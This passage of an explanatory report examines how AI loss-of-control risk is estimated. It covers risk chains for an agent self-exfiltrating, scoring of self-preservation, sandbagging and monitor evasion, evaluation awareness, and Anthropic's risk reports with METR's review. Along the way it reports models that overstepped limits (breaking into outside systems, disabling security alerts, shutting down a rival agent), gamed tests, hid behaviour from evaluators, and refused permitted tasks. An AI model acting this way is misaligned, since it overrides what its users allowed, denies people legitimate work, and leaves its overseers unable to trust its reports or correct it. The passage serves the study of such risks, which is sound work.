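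Some relevant data exist. *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents* (2026) cites two studies that used tens of thousands of runs by AI agents to estimate how likely an agent was at each step to claim a reward too early. This failure is much less serious than an escape, but researchers could measure the rates of other failures in the same way.

### A three-step example

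Suppose a company uses an AI agent internally for a year, and its analysts identify one path to a loss of control. On this path, the agent tries to copy itself to an outside server, the company's safeguards fail to stop it, and people can't find the copy and shut it down. The figures in the table are invented.

| Case | Agent tries | Safeguards fail | People can't shut it down | Risk per year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
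| Analysts' estimate | 10% | 5% | 2% | 1 in 10,000 |
| Safeguards ten times worse | 10% | 50% | 2% | 1 in 1,000 |
| Every step ten times worse | 100% | 50% | 20% | 1 in 10 |
| Original figures, but the last two failures coincide | 10% | 5% | 2% | 1 in 500 |

The analysts' estimate equals the NRC's guideline for core damage. A tenfold error in any step changes the result tenfold, so a precise estimate of one step can't make up for a poor estimate of another. A company might run hundreds of shutdown drills and still be wrong by a factor of ten because it misjudged how likely the agent was to try. The true risk is one in ten if all three estimates are ten times too low, and one in ten million if they are all ten times too high.

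In the last row, every individual estimate is correct. The analysts multiplied the safeguards' 5% failure rate by the 2% failure rate for shutdown and concluded that both protections would fail in 0.1% of attempts. But suppose both rely on the same monitoring software, so an agent that can fool it defeats both. If shutdown fails only when the safeguards have also failed, both protections fail in 2% of attempts, and the risk is twenty times what the analysts calculated.

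This kind of overlap seems likely in AI, because a model that is good at writing malicious software is probably also good at avoiding detection. Jackson and colleagues say that most current risk models treat the steps as independent. Modelling the connections quickly becomes harder as steps are added, since five steps have ten pairs that might be connected and ten steps have 45.

The example also assumes that the agent gets only one attempt. If the agent could make 100 independent attempts without anyone intervening, the annual risk would rise from one in 10,000 to almost one in 100. A realistic model would have to include the chance that someone notices a failed attempt and stops the agent.

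A full assessment would add up many such paths, and the total would be too low if the analysts overlooked any. Some participants at Jackson and colleagues' workshop thought that many current methods may in effect give only a lower bound. A lower bound can show that a model is too dangerous to release, but not that it is safe enough. In *Reward Hacking and Agent Containment Failure* (2026), Ozer, Erenay and Berber multiplied the probabilities of five steps in a chain based on the Hugging Face break-in, but they assumed all of the inputs and warn that the percentages apply only within their simulation.

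Other researchers doubt that fault trees and event trees suit the problem at all. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) replaces them with methods that examine how the parts of an organisation and its software control one another. Such an analysis might show that an alert never reaches the person who could stop an agent, even though every component works as designed. It wouldn't estimate how likely that failure is to end in disaster.

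### A score built from warning signs

In *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tried to measure the danger from models' behaviour. They used the idea from criminology that harmful conduct requires a motive, the ability to act and weak control. They split these three conditions into 13 aspects, including self-preservation, hacking ability and deception, and tested 13 leading models on 29 tasks.

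To test for self-preservation, researchers found dilemmas in which a model consistently chose the same option. They then changed the dilemmas so that choosing that option would threaten the model's survival, and counted how often it switched. To detect sandbagging, which is deliberate underperformance, they asked the model questions about dangerous subjects, once after telling it that it was in a monitored test and once after telling it that it was in unmonitored use. A model that did worse in the monitored test was presumably sandbagging.

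The researchers averaged the results for motive (M), capability (C) and evasion of monitoring (E), each on a scale from 0 to 1, and multiplied them:

score = M × C × E

A model with scores of 0.4 for motive, 0.7 for capability and 0.4 for evasion would have a combined score of 0.112. The scores are multiplied on the assumption that all three factors are necessary, so a model with no harmful motive would score zero however capable it was.

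The 13 models scored between 0.06 and 0.17, and the more capable ones did not always score higher. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro had similar capabilities, but Gemini was more likely to evade monitoring. Most models were good at recognising that they were being observed (average 0.71), but far less prone to sandbagging (0.18) or sabotage (0.21). Three of Alibaba's Qwen models scored 18–33% higher for harmful motives when they reasoned at length before answering.

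To test whether the score is predictive, the researchers ran each model through 400 simulated cases. A model failed a case if it carried out the harmful task and an older model, GPT-4.1, didn't notice. The correlation between models' scores and their average failure rates was 0.84, where 1 would be a perfect straight line. The correlation was weaker for individual scenarios, at 0.57. These results are promising, but they come from only 13 models, five of them from the Qwen family. A standard calculation gives a plausible range of about 0.54 to 0.95 for the 0.84 correlation.

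At least some of the simulations also prompted the models to misbehave, a weakness they share with the four games by Engels and colleagues. In one published example, the agent's instructions were to save dangerous code in a hidden folder before deleting the original.

Huang and colleagues describe the score as a measure of how close a model is to the conditions under which people could lose control, not as the probability that they will. It combines answers to chemistry questions, success at programming and choices in staged dilemmas, and the product is not the chance of any event. It also doesn't match the failure rates in the simulations. Qwen3.5-27B failed 32% of the cases, but no model scored above 0.17. A high correlation doesn't show that the scores can be read as probabilities, because doubling every score would leave the correlation unchanged.

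The score is more useful for comparing models and finding their weaknesses. When the researchers retrained Qwen3.5-27B on the harmful motives on which it scored worst, its failure rate fell from 32% to 25%. The rate fell to 22% when they also told the monitor which kinds of evasion to expect.

### Asking experts

Figures that nobody has measured have to come from people's judgement. Structured expert elicitation is meant to produce better judgements than the percentages company leaders give in interviews. A facilitator divides the question into precise parts and asks each expert for a range as well as a best guess. In a Delphi study, the experts answer separately, see the group's answers and reasons, then revise their own.

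Asking experts to estimate the risk is slow and expensive. The cyberattack researchers held a Delphi study with nine security experts for just one scenario. They also tried language models as estimators and had one expert check the results for implausible values. Jackson and colleagues report that few people know enough about both AI and a field such as cybersecurity, and that experts struggle when they have no data to start from. Language models cost far less, but using them to estimate how dangerous similar models are is somewhat circular, especially if the worry is that such models might deceive their evaluators.

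The Forecasting Research Institute, a non-profit, runs a standing panel of AI experts and skilled forecasters who regularly answer questions about AI's progress and effects. Unlike a single survey, a standing panel lets researchers check near-term forecasts as they come due and give more weight to the people who were right. But someone who accurately predicts next year's AI test scores may still be bad at predicting a loss of control, and it would be hard to find this out in advance.

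Combining the experts' answers also requires choosing which kind of average to use. If one expert puts a risk at 20% and another at 0.01%, the ordinary average is about 10%. The geometric mean, which gives more influence to very low estimates, is about 0.45%. When experts disagree this much, the choice of average can change the combined estimate more than anything they have learned from one another.

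### Safety cases

Safety cases, which OpenAI already writes before some training runs, don't have to include a numerical estimate of risk. Each starts with a claim, such as "this model can safely write code inside the company", and supports it with narrower claims and evidence. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) notes that most structured analysis of AI risk scenarios has focused on safety cases. One published template argues for safety by explaining why a model couldn't carry out particular cyberattacks.

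A company making an inability argument about loss of control might cite tests in which the model failed to copy itself to another server. If the tests are reliable, the company doesn't need to estimate how often the model would try. But the argument fails once a model gains the ability. The company must then argue that its safeguards would work or that the model wouldn't try, both of which are harder to establish.

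Wisakanto and colleagues identify two weaknesses in safety cases. A company that wants a convincing argument may define the model's use too narrowly and leave out risks that arise elsewhere. A single false claim can also undermine the whole case. If a safety case depends on five independent claims and a reviewer is 95% sure of each, the probability that all five are true is about 77%.

Jackson and colleagues see safety cases and risk models as complementary, since the numbers from a risk model can serve as evidence in a safety case. The FAA already combines the two approaches. A manufacturer must calculate that a catastrophic failure is extremely unlikely and also show that no single fault could cause one.

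### Comparing the methods

| Method | What it needs | What it produces | How to check it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Probabilistic risk assessment | A list of paths to harm and an estimate for each step | A probability or a broad band | Compare single steps with tests and incidents, and vary the inputs |
| Behavioural score | Results from many tests of each model | A ranking and a list of weaknesses | See whether it predicts failures in new models and more realistic simulations |
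| Expert elicitation | Precise questions and well-informed people | A probability with a range | Score the same people's near-term forecasts |
| Safety case | Claims, evidence and a defined use | An argument, sometimes with numbers | Have outsiders look for false claims and omissions |

None of these checks compares an estimate with actual losses of control, whereas insurers can compare a flood model with records of floods. The behavioural score comes closest, but the outcomes it uses are simulated.

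A safety case that includes a risk assessment with broad bands is probably the most useful combination for a decision about a particular release. It would show outsiders which steps the conclusion depends on and where the developer is guessing. Behavioural tests could help estimate how likely a model is to misbehave, and experts could fill the remaining gaps. The Elo-based calculation could supply at most one of the estimates, the chance that a weaker AI overseer misses something.

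## Are the estimates reliable enough to act on?

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who study AI at Princeton University, think that probabilities of AI catastrophe are too unreliable for governments to use. They argued this in 2024 in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, which they reissued in October 2026 in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, because such figures were influencing public debate more than ever. They consider the latest estimates "no more rigorous than the ones from 2024".

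They don't object to forecasting in general, and Narayanan advises the Forecasting Research Institute's standing panel on AI. They accept that catastrophe forecasts may help companies make their own decisions. But a government that restricts what people may do, for example by limiting the open release of AI models, has to justify the restriction to those people. A percentage doesn't justify it unless the forecaster can explain where the number came from. Tegmark wanted companies to do the calculation and hoped the result would influence governments, so the objection applies only to the second part of his proposal.

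### Where could a probability come from?

Narayanan and Kapoor consider three possible sources: past frequencies, a reliable theory and personal judgement.

Insurers estimate a driver's risk from how often similar drivers, known as a reference class, have had accidents. To estimate the risk of extinction from AI, people have tried using animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents with mass deaths as reference classes. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that we can learn nothing from these about losing control of a superintelligent system. Counting the deaths that AI has caused so far wouldn't help either. The blogger titotal points out in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain* that this would probably give a very low risk of extinction, but only for today's technology.

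Even for events that have already happened, the estimated rate depends on the choice of reference class. In 2026 Anthropic searched its records for cases in which its Claude models had broken into real outside systems during tests. According to its report *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the company first scanned about 141,000 transcripts in which it thought Claude could have reached the internet, and identified three incidents, or one per 47,000 transcripts. It later scanned about 481 million transcripts of many kinds and found four incidents in all, or one per 120 million. The second rate is about 2,500 times lower, mainly because most of the added transcripts came from situations where a break-in was much less likely. All four incidents also happened in tests built by the same outside partner, so we can infer little about other settings from either rate.

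A theory can replace a long record of past events. Astronomers have never observed an asteroid impact large enough to cause a global catastrophe, but they have observed thousands of small ones. They can extrapolate from these to larger impacts and use physics to work out how large an impact would have to be to cause a global catastrophe. AI risk depends on technological progress and on what governments do, and Narayanan and Kapoor see no comparable way to model either.

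The remaining basis for an estimate is personal judgement, which people sometimes defend by pointing to the forecaster's record. Narayanan and Kapoor use a thought experiment to show how hard it is to judge forecasts of rare events this way. Two forecasters know the true probability of every event. One always reports it, and the other does too but never goes below 1%, even when the true probability is one in a million. Proving that the first is better would take around a hundred million forecasts under one common scoring rule, and around a trillion under another. Some rules also penalise underestimates without limit, so a forecaster who gives zero probability to something that then happens can never recover, which gives unsure forecasters a reason to estimate high.

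We can't use a forecaster's good record to decide whether to believe 1% or one in a million. Larger figures are easier to check, since a hundred or so forecasts would usually expose someone who says 10% when the truth is 1%. But those forecasts would have to concern similar events, and for loss of control there are none. This lack of similar events is therefore the more serious objection to the estimates that people argue about most.

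Two writers who have spent part of their careers disputing predictions of environmental catastrophe made a similar argument in the Breakthrough Journal in November 2026. They want people to examine the actual paths to disaster and the assumptions behind precise-looking numbers. They also think extinction is the wrong standard, and cite a 2025 study by the research organisation RAND Corporation that ruled out extinction by nuclear war because there are too few warheads, even though such a war might kill billions.

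Both points seem right. Their claim that every high-profile incident happened in conditions designed to test a model's limits is less reassuring, because the attack on Hugging Face began in a test but targeted a real company. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) also reports that OpenAI disclosed an internal case in which a user told an agent not to send messages on Slack, a workplace chat service, and the agent switched off security alerts as well.

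### How far apart are the experts?

Engels and colleagues cite Amodei's and LeCun's views on whether a superintelligent AI would escape control, along with that of the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton, who considers escape the default outcome. In a tournament in late 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute asked a different question of AI experts and "superforecasters", who have good records of predicting other events. Narayanan and Kapoor discuss the results.

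| Who | When | Estimate | Event |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Yann LeCun | reported in 2025 | negligible | Superintelligent AI escapes control |
| Dario Amodei | 2023 | 10–20% | Superintelligent AI escapes control |
| Geoffrey Hinton | reported in 2025 | the default outcome | Superintelligent AI escapes control |
| Max Tegmark | 2025 | 90% | Highly advanced AI becomes an existential threat |
| AI experts in the tournament | late 2022 | median 3%, middle half 0.25–12% | AI causes human extinction by 2100 |
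| Superforecasters in the tournament | late 2022 | median 0.38%, middle half roughly 0–1% | AI causes human extinction by 2100 |

More recently, Evan Hubinger of Anthropic put the chance that AI kills off humanity above 10%, according to an opinion piece in the Hindustan Times.

Some of these figures are easier to reconcile than they look. Someone might see a 50% chance that anyone builds superintelligence by 2100, a 20% chance that it then escapes control, and a 30% chance that an escape leads to extinction. That person would agree with Amodei's upper figure for escape and, because 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.3 is 3%, with the AI experts' median for extinction. But LeCun and Hinton do disagree, at least as Engels and colleagues report their views, because both are talking about escape. Few of the tournament's participants changed their minds, even though they answered identical questions and spent months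 trying to persuade one another.

The figures also depend on what people will do about the danger. A reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay compared AI with asteroids. If we were certain to deflect any dangerous asteroid, the risk would be close to zero, but we would still need to look for them. Astronomers avoid this problem by leaving human action out of the calculation, but nobody can do that for AI because it exists only if people build it. The reader thought this made probabilities of AI catastrophe useless. It is less of a problem for a company deciding whether to release a model, because the company can compare the risk of releasing it with the risk of keeping it back.

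People can agree on a number and still interpret it differently. Lina Khan, while chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, described her views as optimistic because she put the chance of doom at only 15%. Narayanan and Kapoor would require a figure about a thousand times lower.

### What can a perfect test record prove?

A developer might hope to replace these opinions with test results. Suppose it runs n independent tests and sees no failures. If the true failure rate is p, the probability of such a clean record is (1 − p)^n. To find the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with the record, statisticians usually set this probability to 5%:

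(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

After 1,000 tests with no failures, the developer can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 0.3%, which is 3 divided by the number of tests. The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. The true rate might be zero, but the tests can't show that, and ruling out very small rates takes a huge number of tests.

| Failure rate to rule out | Clean tests needed | Time, with 10,000 one-hour tests running at once |
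| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 1 hour |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 3 hours |
| 1 in a million | 3 million | 12.5 days |
| 1 in a billion | 3 billion | 34 years |

A rich company may be able to reach a failure rate of one in a million tasks. That rate would still allow ten failures a day in a model that carries out ten million tasks daily, though most would be far less serious than a loss of control.

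The tests must also be independent. If a company writes 1,000 tests by rewording ten scenarios, and the model responds the same way to every version of a scenario, the company has effectively run only ten tests. Passing all ten is consistent with a failure rate of up to 26%.

The limit also holds only for conditions like those in the tests. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues report tests by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) of whether four frontier models would sabotage safety research while working as coding assistants in an AI lab. The tests found no confirmed case of sabotage. This is good evidence about those models in that job, but it sets no limit on what their successors would do, or on what the same models would do if they ran a company's computer network. No responsible tester would provide the condition that matters most for loss of control,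 which is a real opportunity to escape permanently.

### Models that recognise tests

Testers can try to imitate such an opportunity, but the model may notice. AISI warned in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that several properties that make it possible to monitor AI systems are weakening. In 96% of runs in one test, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese report on the findings. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that the evaluator was reading its thoughts.

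A model that considers whether it is being tested may still dismiss the idea or behave no differently. Anthropic looked in the models' internal activity for signs that awareness of a test had shaped a specific choice, and found them in 43% of its audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, up from 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. But Anthropic revealed little about whether those choices made the models look safer or more dangerous, as Cheema (2026) complains in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*.

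Testers can't rely on a model to tell them when it recognises a test. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* reports that in AISI's tests, the earlier Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time but disclosed this in only 2.3% of interactions. Anthropic has acknowledged that its models may recognise tests more consistently than researchers believe, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*.

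One worry is that models behave better when they think they are being tested. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, described evidence for this in a talk, *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*. Covert harmful behaviour increased when researchers suppressed a model's awareness of being in a test and decreased when they added awareness.

OpenAI found the opposite in a study published in November 2026. Its researchers Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen compared how well six models respected warnings in a safety test and in similar real programming work. All six did worse in the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points, Infobae reports. The models' reasoning often mentioned that they were in a test, but in many cases it misidentified the test's purpose. The models succeeded in 61.3% of attempts when their reasoning correctly stated that they were supposed to respect the warnings,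 but in 22.8% when it stated that they were supposed to resist malicious instructions, presumably because they treated the warnings as an attack. The researchers caution that they could match tests with real cases only approximately.

Evaluation awareness can therefore make a model look better or worse than it is, and testers can't correct for it by adding a safety margin. It could also greatly weaken the evidence from a clean record. Suppose a model recognises 96% of tests and never misbehaves in those. Only 40 of 1,000 clean tests would then be evidence of how it behaves when it doesn't think it is being tested, and the upper limit on its failure rate in those conditions would rise from 0.3% to about 7%. AISI's figure doesn't show that any model behaves this way, but testers can't rule it out from a clean record.

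One solution is to base tests on real use. In OpenAI's Deployment Simulation method, a new model writes the next reply in anonymised conversations that users had with an older model. Researchers count the failures, predict how common each kind will be after release, and later check the prediction. They tested the method on about 1.3 million conversations and four models. The Decoder reports in *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail* that when a failure's frequency changed significantly between models, the method correctly predicted the direction of the change 92% of the time, compared with 54% for standard tests.

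This method is a big improvement for predicting common failures, because the predictions can be checked against what actually happens. It helps much less with disasters too rare to appear in a million conversations. It is also harder to use with agents, which may notice inconsistencies in the simulated tool responses.

### Training to pass the test

The second measurement problem is that a test becomes less informative once developers aim for a good result. The Hindustan Times piece cites Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

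This can happen even if nobody trains a model on the test questions. Suppose a company's models fail 1% of the time, and it will release only a model that passes 100 tests without a failure. Each version has a 37% chance of passing by luck. If the company tries up to five versions, it has a 90% chance of getting one that passes. It can then truthfully report a clean record for the model it releases, although that model is no safer than the others.

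Training can also teach a model to hide its failures. According to the Breakthrough Journal essay, training in the Hugging Face case rewarded cheating that went undetected, which encouraged both the cheating and the cover-up. Anthropic accidentally let the written reasoning of two models, Mythos and Opus 4.7, influence their training. The post *where we are on evaluation awareness* suggests this may have taught them to write reasoning that looks good to a monitor.

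A company can reduce these problems by keeping some tests away from the people who train the model and using each only once. But if the model fails and the company retrains it, the company needs new tests.

### Why use numbers at all?

Molly Hickman of the forecasting site Metaculus replied to Narayanan and Kapoor in *a case for nuanced risk assessment* (2024). She argues that everyone who makes a decision about AI already has some view of the risk. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that suit "a range of possible estimates" and say that restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk. Hickman asks what range they have in mind and how large the increase would be. Giving a number instead of a word such as "negligible" makes these assumptions visible and open to criticism.

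In her example, someone puts the risk of an AI catastrophe at one in a million and the chance of an AI-enabled cyberattack that shuts down the US power grid for a day at 1%. After such an attack, this person would raise the catastrophe estimate to one in a thousand. These figures contradict each other, because a 1% chance of ending up at one in a thousand already implies a risk of at least one in 100,000, ten times the stated figure. If the person had called the risk "very low" and promised to worry more after an attack, nobody could have spotted the mistake.

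Hickman also argues that changes in an estimate are informative. On Metaculus, the estimated chance that Russia would invade Ukraine before 2023 rose from 34% in mid-December 2021 to 45% in late January and 70% on 11 February, while newspapers were still publishing confident predictions both that Russia would invade and that it wouldn't. Russia invaded on 24 February. This example supports forecasting, but it is only partly relevant to AI, because those forecasters could watch troops gather at a border and knew they would soon find out whether they were right. A rising estimate of AI catastrophe might only mean that the forecasters are more frightened.

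Giving a range can be more honest than giving a single figure. In *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, Bates put the chance of a catastrophe from out-of-control AI at about 1.6%, but warned that averages mislead when the uncertainty spans several orders of magnitude.

Wide uncertainty may be a reason not to release a model. Suppose a company thinks the chance that a release ends in disaster is equally likely to be one in 100 or one in 100,000. The average is about one in 200, and nearly all of it comes from the higher figure. If a few months of research could show that the higher figure is wrong, the estimated risk would fall by a factor of 500, which might well justify the delay.

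Narayanan and Kapoor are wary of this kind of reasoning and compare it to Pascal's wager, in which even a tiny chance of an infinite reward outweighs everything else. If the harm is large enough, anyone can justify almost any restriction by naming a probability. That is a good reason to demand evidence that the higher figure is plausible, but it doesn't mean that uncertainty favours going ahead. Aryeh Englander, commenting on their AI Snake Oil essay, objected that if the forecasts are so unreliable, Narayanan and Kapoor can't be confident that restrictions are unnecessary.

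Much of this dispute is about who should have to prove what. Narayanan and Kapoor place the burden of proof on people who want governments to limit others' freedom, while nuclear regulators place it on the company that wants to run the reactor. A company that builds a risky AI system and controls most of the evidence about it is more like the reactor operator, so it seems reasonable to expect it to make the case for release. A government would need more than a company's failure to prove its models safe to justify banning a whole class of models.

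### Which uses survive?

Comparisons of specific failures are the most reliable. The security company Gray Swan measured how often models cheat on tasks in 25 scenarios. The rates ranged from 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, according to Fakti's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores*. Evaluation awareness might explain the gap between Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, which cheated 4.1% of the time, but it is unlikely to explain all of the 62-point gap between Astra and Gemini. Customers can act on a difference that large whatever they think about superintelligence.

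Trends are harder to interpret, because each generation of models recognises tests more easily. XenoSpectrum reports in *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) that Anthropic's newer models behaved better than Mythos 5 in recent assessments, and that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether this was because of better training or because the models recognised the tests.

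An estimate for a particular release, with a range for each step, is still useful, but it gives better grounds for delaying the release than for approving it. The company has good reason to wait if the risk is too high even with the most favourable plausible figures. If the risk is acceptable only with those figures, the company hasn't shown that the model is safe. A clean test record can support a claim that a specific failure is uncommon, but not a claim that the chance of losing control is as low as one in a million.

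A single percentage for the risk from superintelligence is not reliable enough to justify a law or a release. Informed people disagree about it by orders of magnitude, and no available test can show who is right. Governments can still act without a reliable figure. Narayanan and Kapoor favour policies that would do some good even if the risk were negligible, and Englander adds that they should also work if it is high. A duty to report serious incidents probably meets both conditions. It would be a small burden compared with a ban, and would begin to build the record of past failures that forecasters lack.

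## What do developers publish about their own risk?

No leading AI developer appears to have published a probability of losing control of its systems. Anthropic, which has written the most detailed assessments, described the risk as "very low" in February 2026 and has described it as "low" since August. OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI mostly publish test results and lists of the abilities that would lead them to add safeguards.

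### What Anthropic's rating covers

Anthropic began with a pilot report in October 2025. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) found a very low but "not fully negligible" risk of misaligned actions that "substantially contribute to later catastrophic outcomes". Anthropic now plans to publish a risk report every three to six months. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger thezvi explains that these reports should be candid about a model's total risk, even when its marginal risk is small because competitors' models are just as dangerous.

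Anthropic described the threat more fully in a February 2026 report on Claude Opus 4.6. In its scenario, a company or government relies on a model for important work, such as writing large amounts of critical code. The model then uses its access to manipulate decisions, plant security flaws or do something else that makes a later catastrophe significantly more likely. The definition includes models that pursue dangerous goals, whether persistently or only in some situations, and models that make innocent mistakes when the stakes are high.

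Anthropic's rating covers disasters that can happen without anyone losing control of a model, which the Compton constant excludes. Suppose a model hides a flaw in a power station's software and never misbehaves again. The model's owners can still correct it or switch it off, but criminals might find the flaw years later and use it to cause a disaster.

The definition would also make the rating hard to convert into a percentage. If a model has a 1% chance of planting such a flaw, and the flaw raises the chance of a catastrophe by one percentage point, the model has added 0.01 percentage points, or one in 10,000, to the chance of a catastrophe. If asked for "the risk", Anthropic could reasonably give either 1% or 0.01%.

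### The argument behind "low"

Anthropic's *Risk Report* from August 2026 describes the company's models as of 15 July. The most capable were Claude Mythos 5 and Model 2, an unreleased model that Anthropic used internally. The 186-page report covers misalignment, automated AI research, and chemical and biological weapons. The LessWrong post *making sense of the misalignment risk model in the anthropic* describes the report's argument about misalignment as the most formal of the three.

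That argument consists of eight claims. Five of them deal with three kinds of misalignment and with what would happen if each existed.

| Kind of misalignment | How worried Anthropic is | Would safeguards prevent a catastrophe? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Misalignment it already knows about | Expected harm is low | Likely |
| Severe misalignment it has missed, which appears only in some situations | Expected harm is low | Likely |
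| Severe misalignment it has missed, which is pervasive | Very unlikely to exist | Somewhat likely |

The other three claims are that the models probably can't do much harm covertly, that Anthropic has considered the right threats, and that there is little risk of someone deliberately engineering a misaligned model.

The bottom row of the table is the most worrying. If a model were secretly misaligned in nearly everything it did, Anthropic thinks its safeguards would be only "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe. It therefore needs to be confident that no such model exists. It gives four reasons for believing this: its experience with earlier models, its experience with adversarially designed training, how it trained these particular models, and the results of its alignment tests. Anthropic judges that two of these reasons make pervasive misalignment "unlikely" and the other two make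 it only "somewhat unlikely", but that together they make it "very unlikely".

Combining them works well only if they don't share a weakness, but they may. If models recognise tests and behave better in them, the alignment tests are less convincing, and so is the good record of earlier models, because Anthropic had to test those too. Anthropic lists this among the argument's limitations. According to Business Standard, it also admits that models may understand its monitoring better than its researchers believe, which would help them exploit gaps. Underestimating what models know about the tests and monitoring could therefore lead Anthropic to underestimate the likelihood of misalignment and overestimate its safeguards.

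### Does "low" correspond to a number?

Anthropic doesn't appear to have assigned a percentage to "low" or "very low", so readers could interpret the argument very differently. One reader might take "very unlikely" to mean a 5% chance that a model is pervasively misaligned, and "somewhat likely" to mean a 60% chance that the safeguards would stop such a model. The chance that a model is misaligned and the safeguards fail to stop it is then 5% × 40%, or 2%. Another reader might take the same words to mean 0.5% and 75%, which gives 0.125%. The first result is 16 times the second, although both readers accept everything Anthropic wrote.

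Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, thinks this problem affects the whole industry. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026), she says that companies don't make structured, standardised claims about risk that anyone could cleanly verify or falsify. They do report results on alignment benchmarks, but she says it is hard to tell whether training has simply taught the models to do well on those benchmarks.

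If Anthropic changes its description of the risk from "very low" to "low", outsiders can tell that it has become more worried, and the numbered claims let them see which part of the argument has changed. But they can't tell whether Anthropic thinks the risk doubled or rose a hundredfold.

### Why the rating rose

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 attributes the change to "increased uncertainty" after the company disclosed that its models had misbehaved in cybersecurity tests. Anthropic had not measured an increase in risk, and thought the evidence could still plausibly support a rating of "very low".

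The August report also describes worrying behaviour in controlled experiments. In one, several Claude agents shared a workspace and competed for resources and good evaluations. Mythos 5 shut down a rival, according to ITmedia's *Mythos 5が「手段を選ばず」「人間を欺き」「競合排除」 AnthropicはフロンティアAIのリスク評価を1段階引き上げ*. In other cases it hid undesirable behaviour from evaluators, and it sometimes refused permitted tasks as harmful. ITmedia presents such behaviour as grounds for the higher rating, but Anthropic's short explanation mentions only the cybersecurity tests.

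The fourth break-in that Anthropic disclosed shows how much a risk rating depends on what the company has noticed. In January 2026, an early version of Opus 4.6 broke into a real outside system. Anthropic's first search missed the break-in, and staff found it in August while assembling transcripts to share with METR, as Anthropic explained in September. Opus 4.6 was the most capable model that the February risk report covered, and Anthropic apparently didn't know about the break-in when it rated the risk "very low" on 24 February.

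The February rating of "very low" partly reflected a gap in Anthropic's records. The rating may still have been right, since one break-in during a misconfigured test is far less serious than a catastrophe. The gap was discovered because an outside evaluator needed the transcripts, which is a good argument for giving evaluators the underlying data as well as the finished report.

Anthropic publishes findings that make it look bad. The section headings in thezvi's commentary *Anthropic Risk Report* refer to training directly on misaligned behaviour during a production run, and to an instance of unmonitored, unrestricted agents with access to sensitive resources. A company that only wanted to reassure people would probably have left these out.

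### What changed with Mythos 5.2

When Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.2 in November, it kept the rating at "low". It went through the August claims and explained which ones the new model affected, rather than writing a new argument. Mythos 5.2 was better at acting covertly, though Anthropic didn't think it was good enough to invalidate the first claim. Its greater abilities also weakened part of the argument that Anthropic hasn't missed any severe misalignment, including the evidence from alignment tests. Anthropic said these conclusions had more support than they needed, and it left the other claims unchanged.

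thezvi, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, tentatively agrees with the rating and likes the format, but fears that Anthropic could write off each small change and keep an argument alive for too long. If every new model made the case 10% weaker, less than half of its original strength would remain after seven models, although no single update would look alarming. Anthropic releases models often enough for this to matter. It could reduce the danger by stating in advance which results would raise the rating to the next level. thezvi makes a similar complaint about the company's biological and cybersecurity tests, where scores keep rising and readers don't know what score would have changed the conclusion.

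### METR accepted the rating but not the method

On 20 October, METR published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers describe their work as "relatively lightweight" because they relied solely on the internal version of the August report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted parts of it but did neither, and METR didn't change any conclusions in response to Anthropic's feedback.

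METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk low. But it based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, and much less on their alignment training or the safeguards around them. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Because of examples kept out of the public version, METR also thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

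A person can consistently accept a conclusion while rejecting the argument for it. A safety inspector might agree that a puppy is unlikely to injure anyone because it is small, but find the owner's evidence that it is friendly and that the fence is sound weak. The inspector would want better evidence once the puppy had grown into a large dog.

METR's agreement also applied only to the models of July 2026. One month after the review, Anthropic reported that Mythos 5.2 was better at acting covertly. The risk from Mythos 5.2 may well still be low, but METR's main reason for judging the earlier models low-risk is now weaker. Evidence that training reliably produces well-behaved models would have stayed valid for longer, but METR found that evidence inadequate.

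Anthropic's doubt about whether it would detect a higher risk is perhaps more damaging. If a method would produce the rating "low" whether the true risk were one in 10,000 or one in 100, we would learn almost nothing from the rating about which is true, even if it happened to be right. Anthropic could check for this problem by applying its method to models that researchers have deliberately made dangerous and seeing whether the rating goes up.

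METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* had already criticised the February report's section on automated research. METR cited its own research on how difficult it is to get well-calibrated answers from the kind of survey Anthropic had used. It also thought Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly accelerate research before automating all of it.

### A threshold with a number in it

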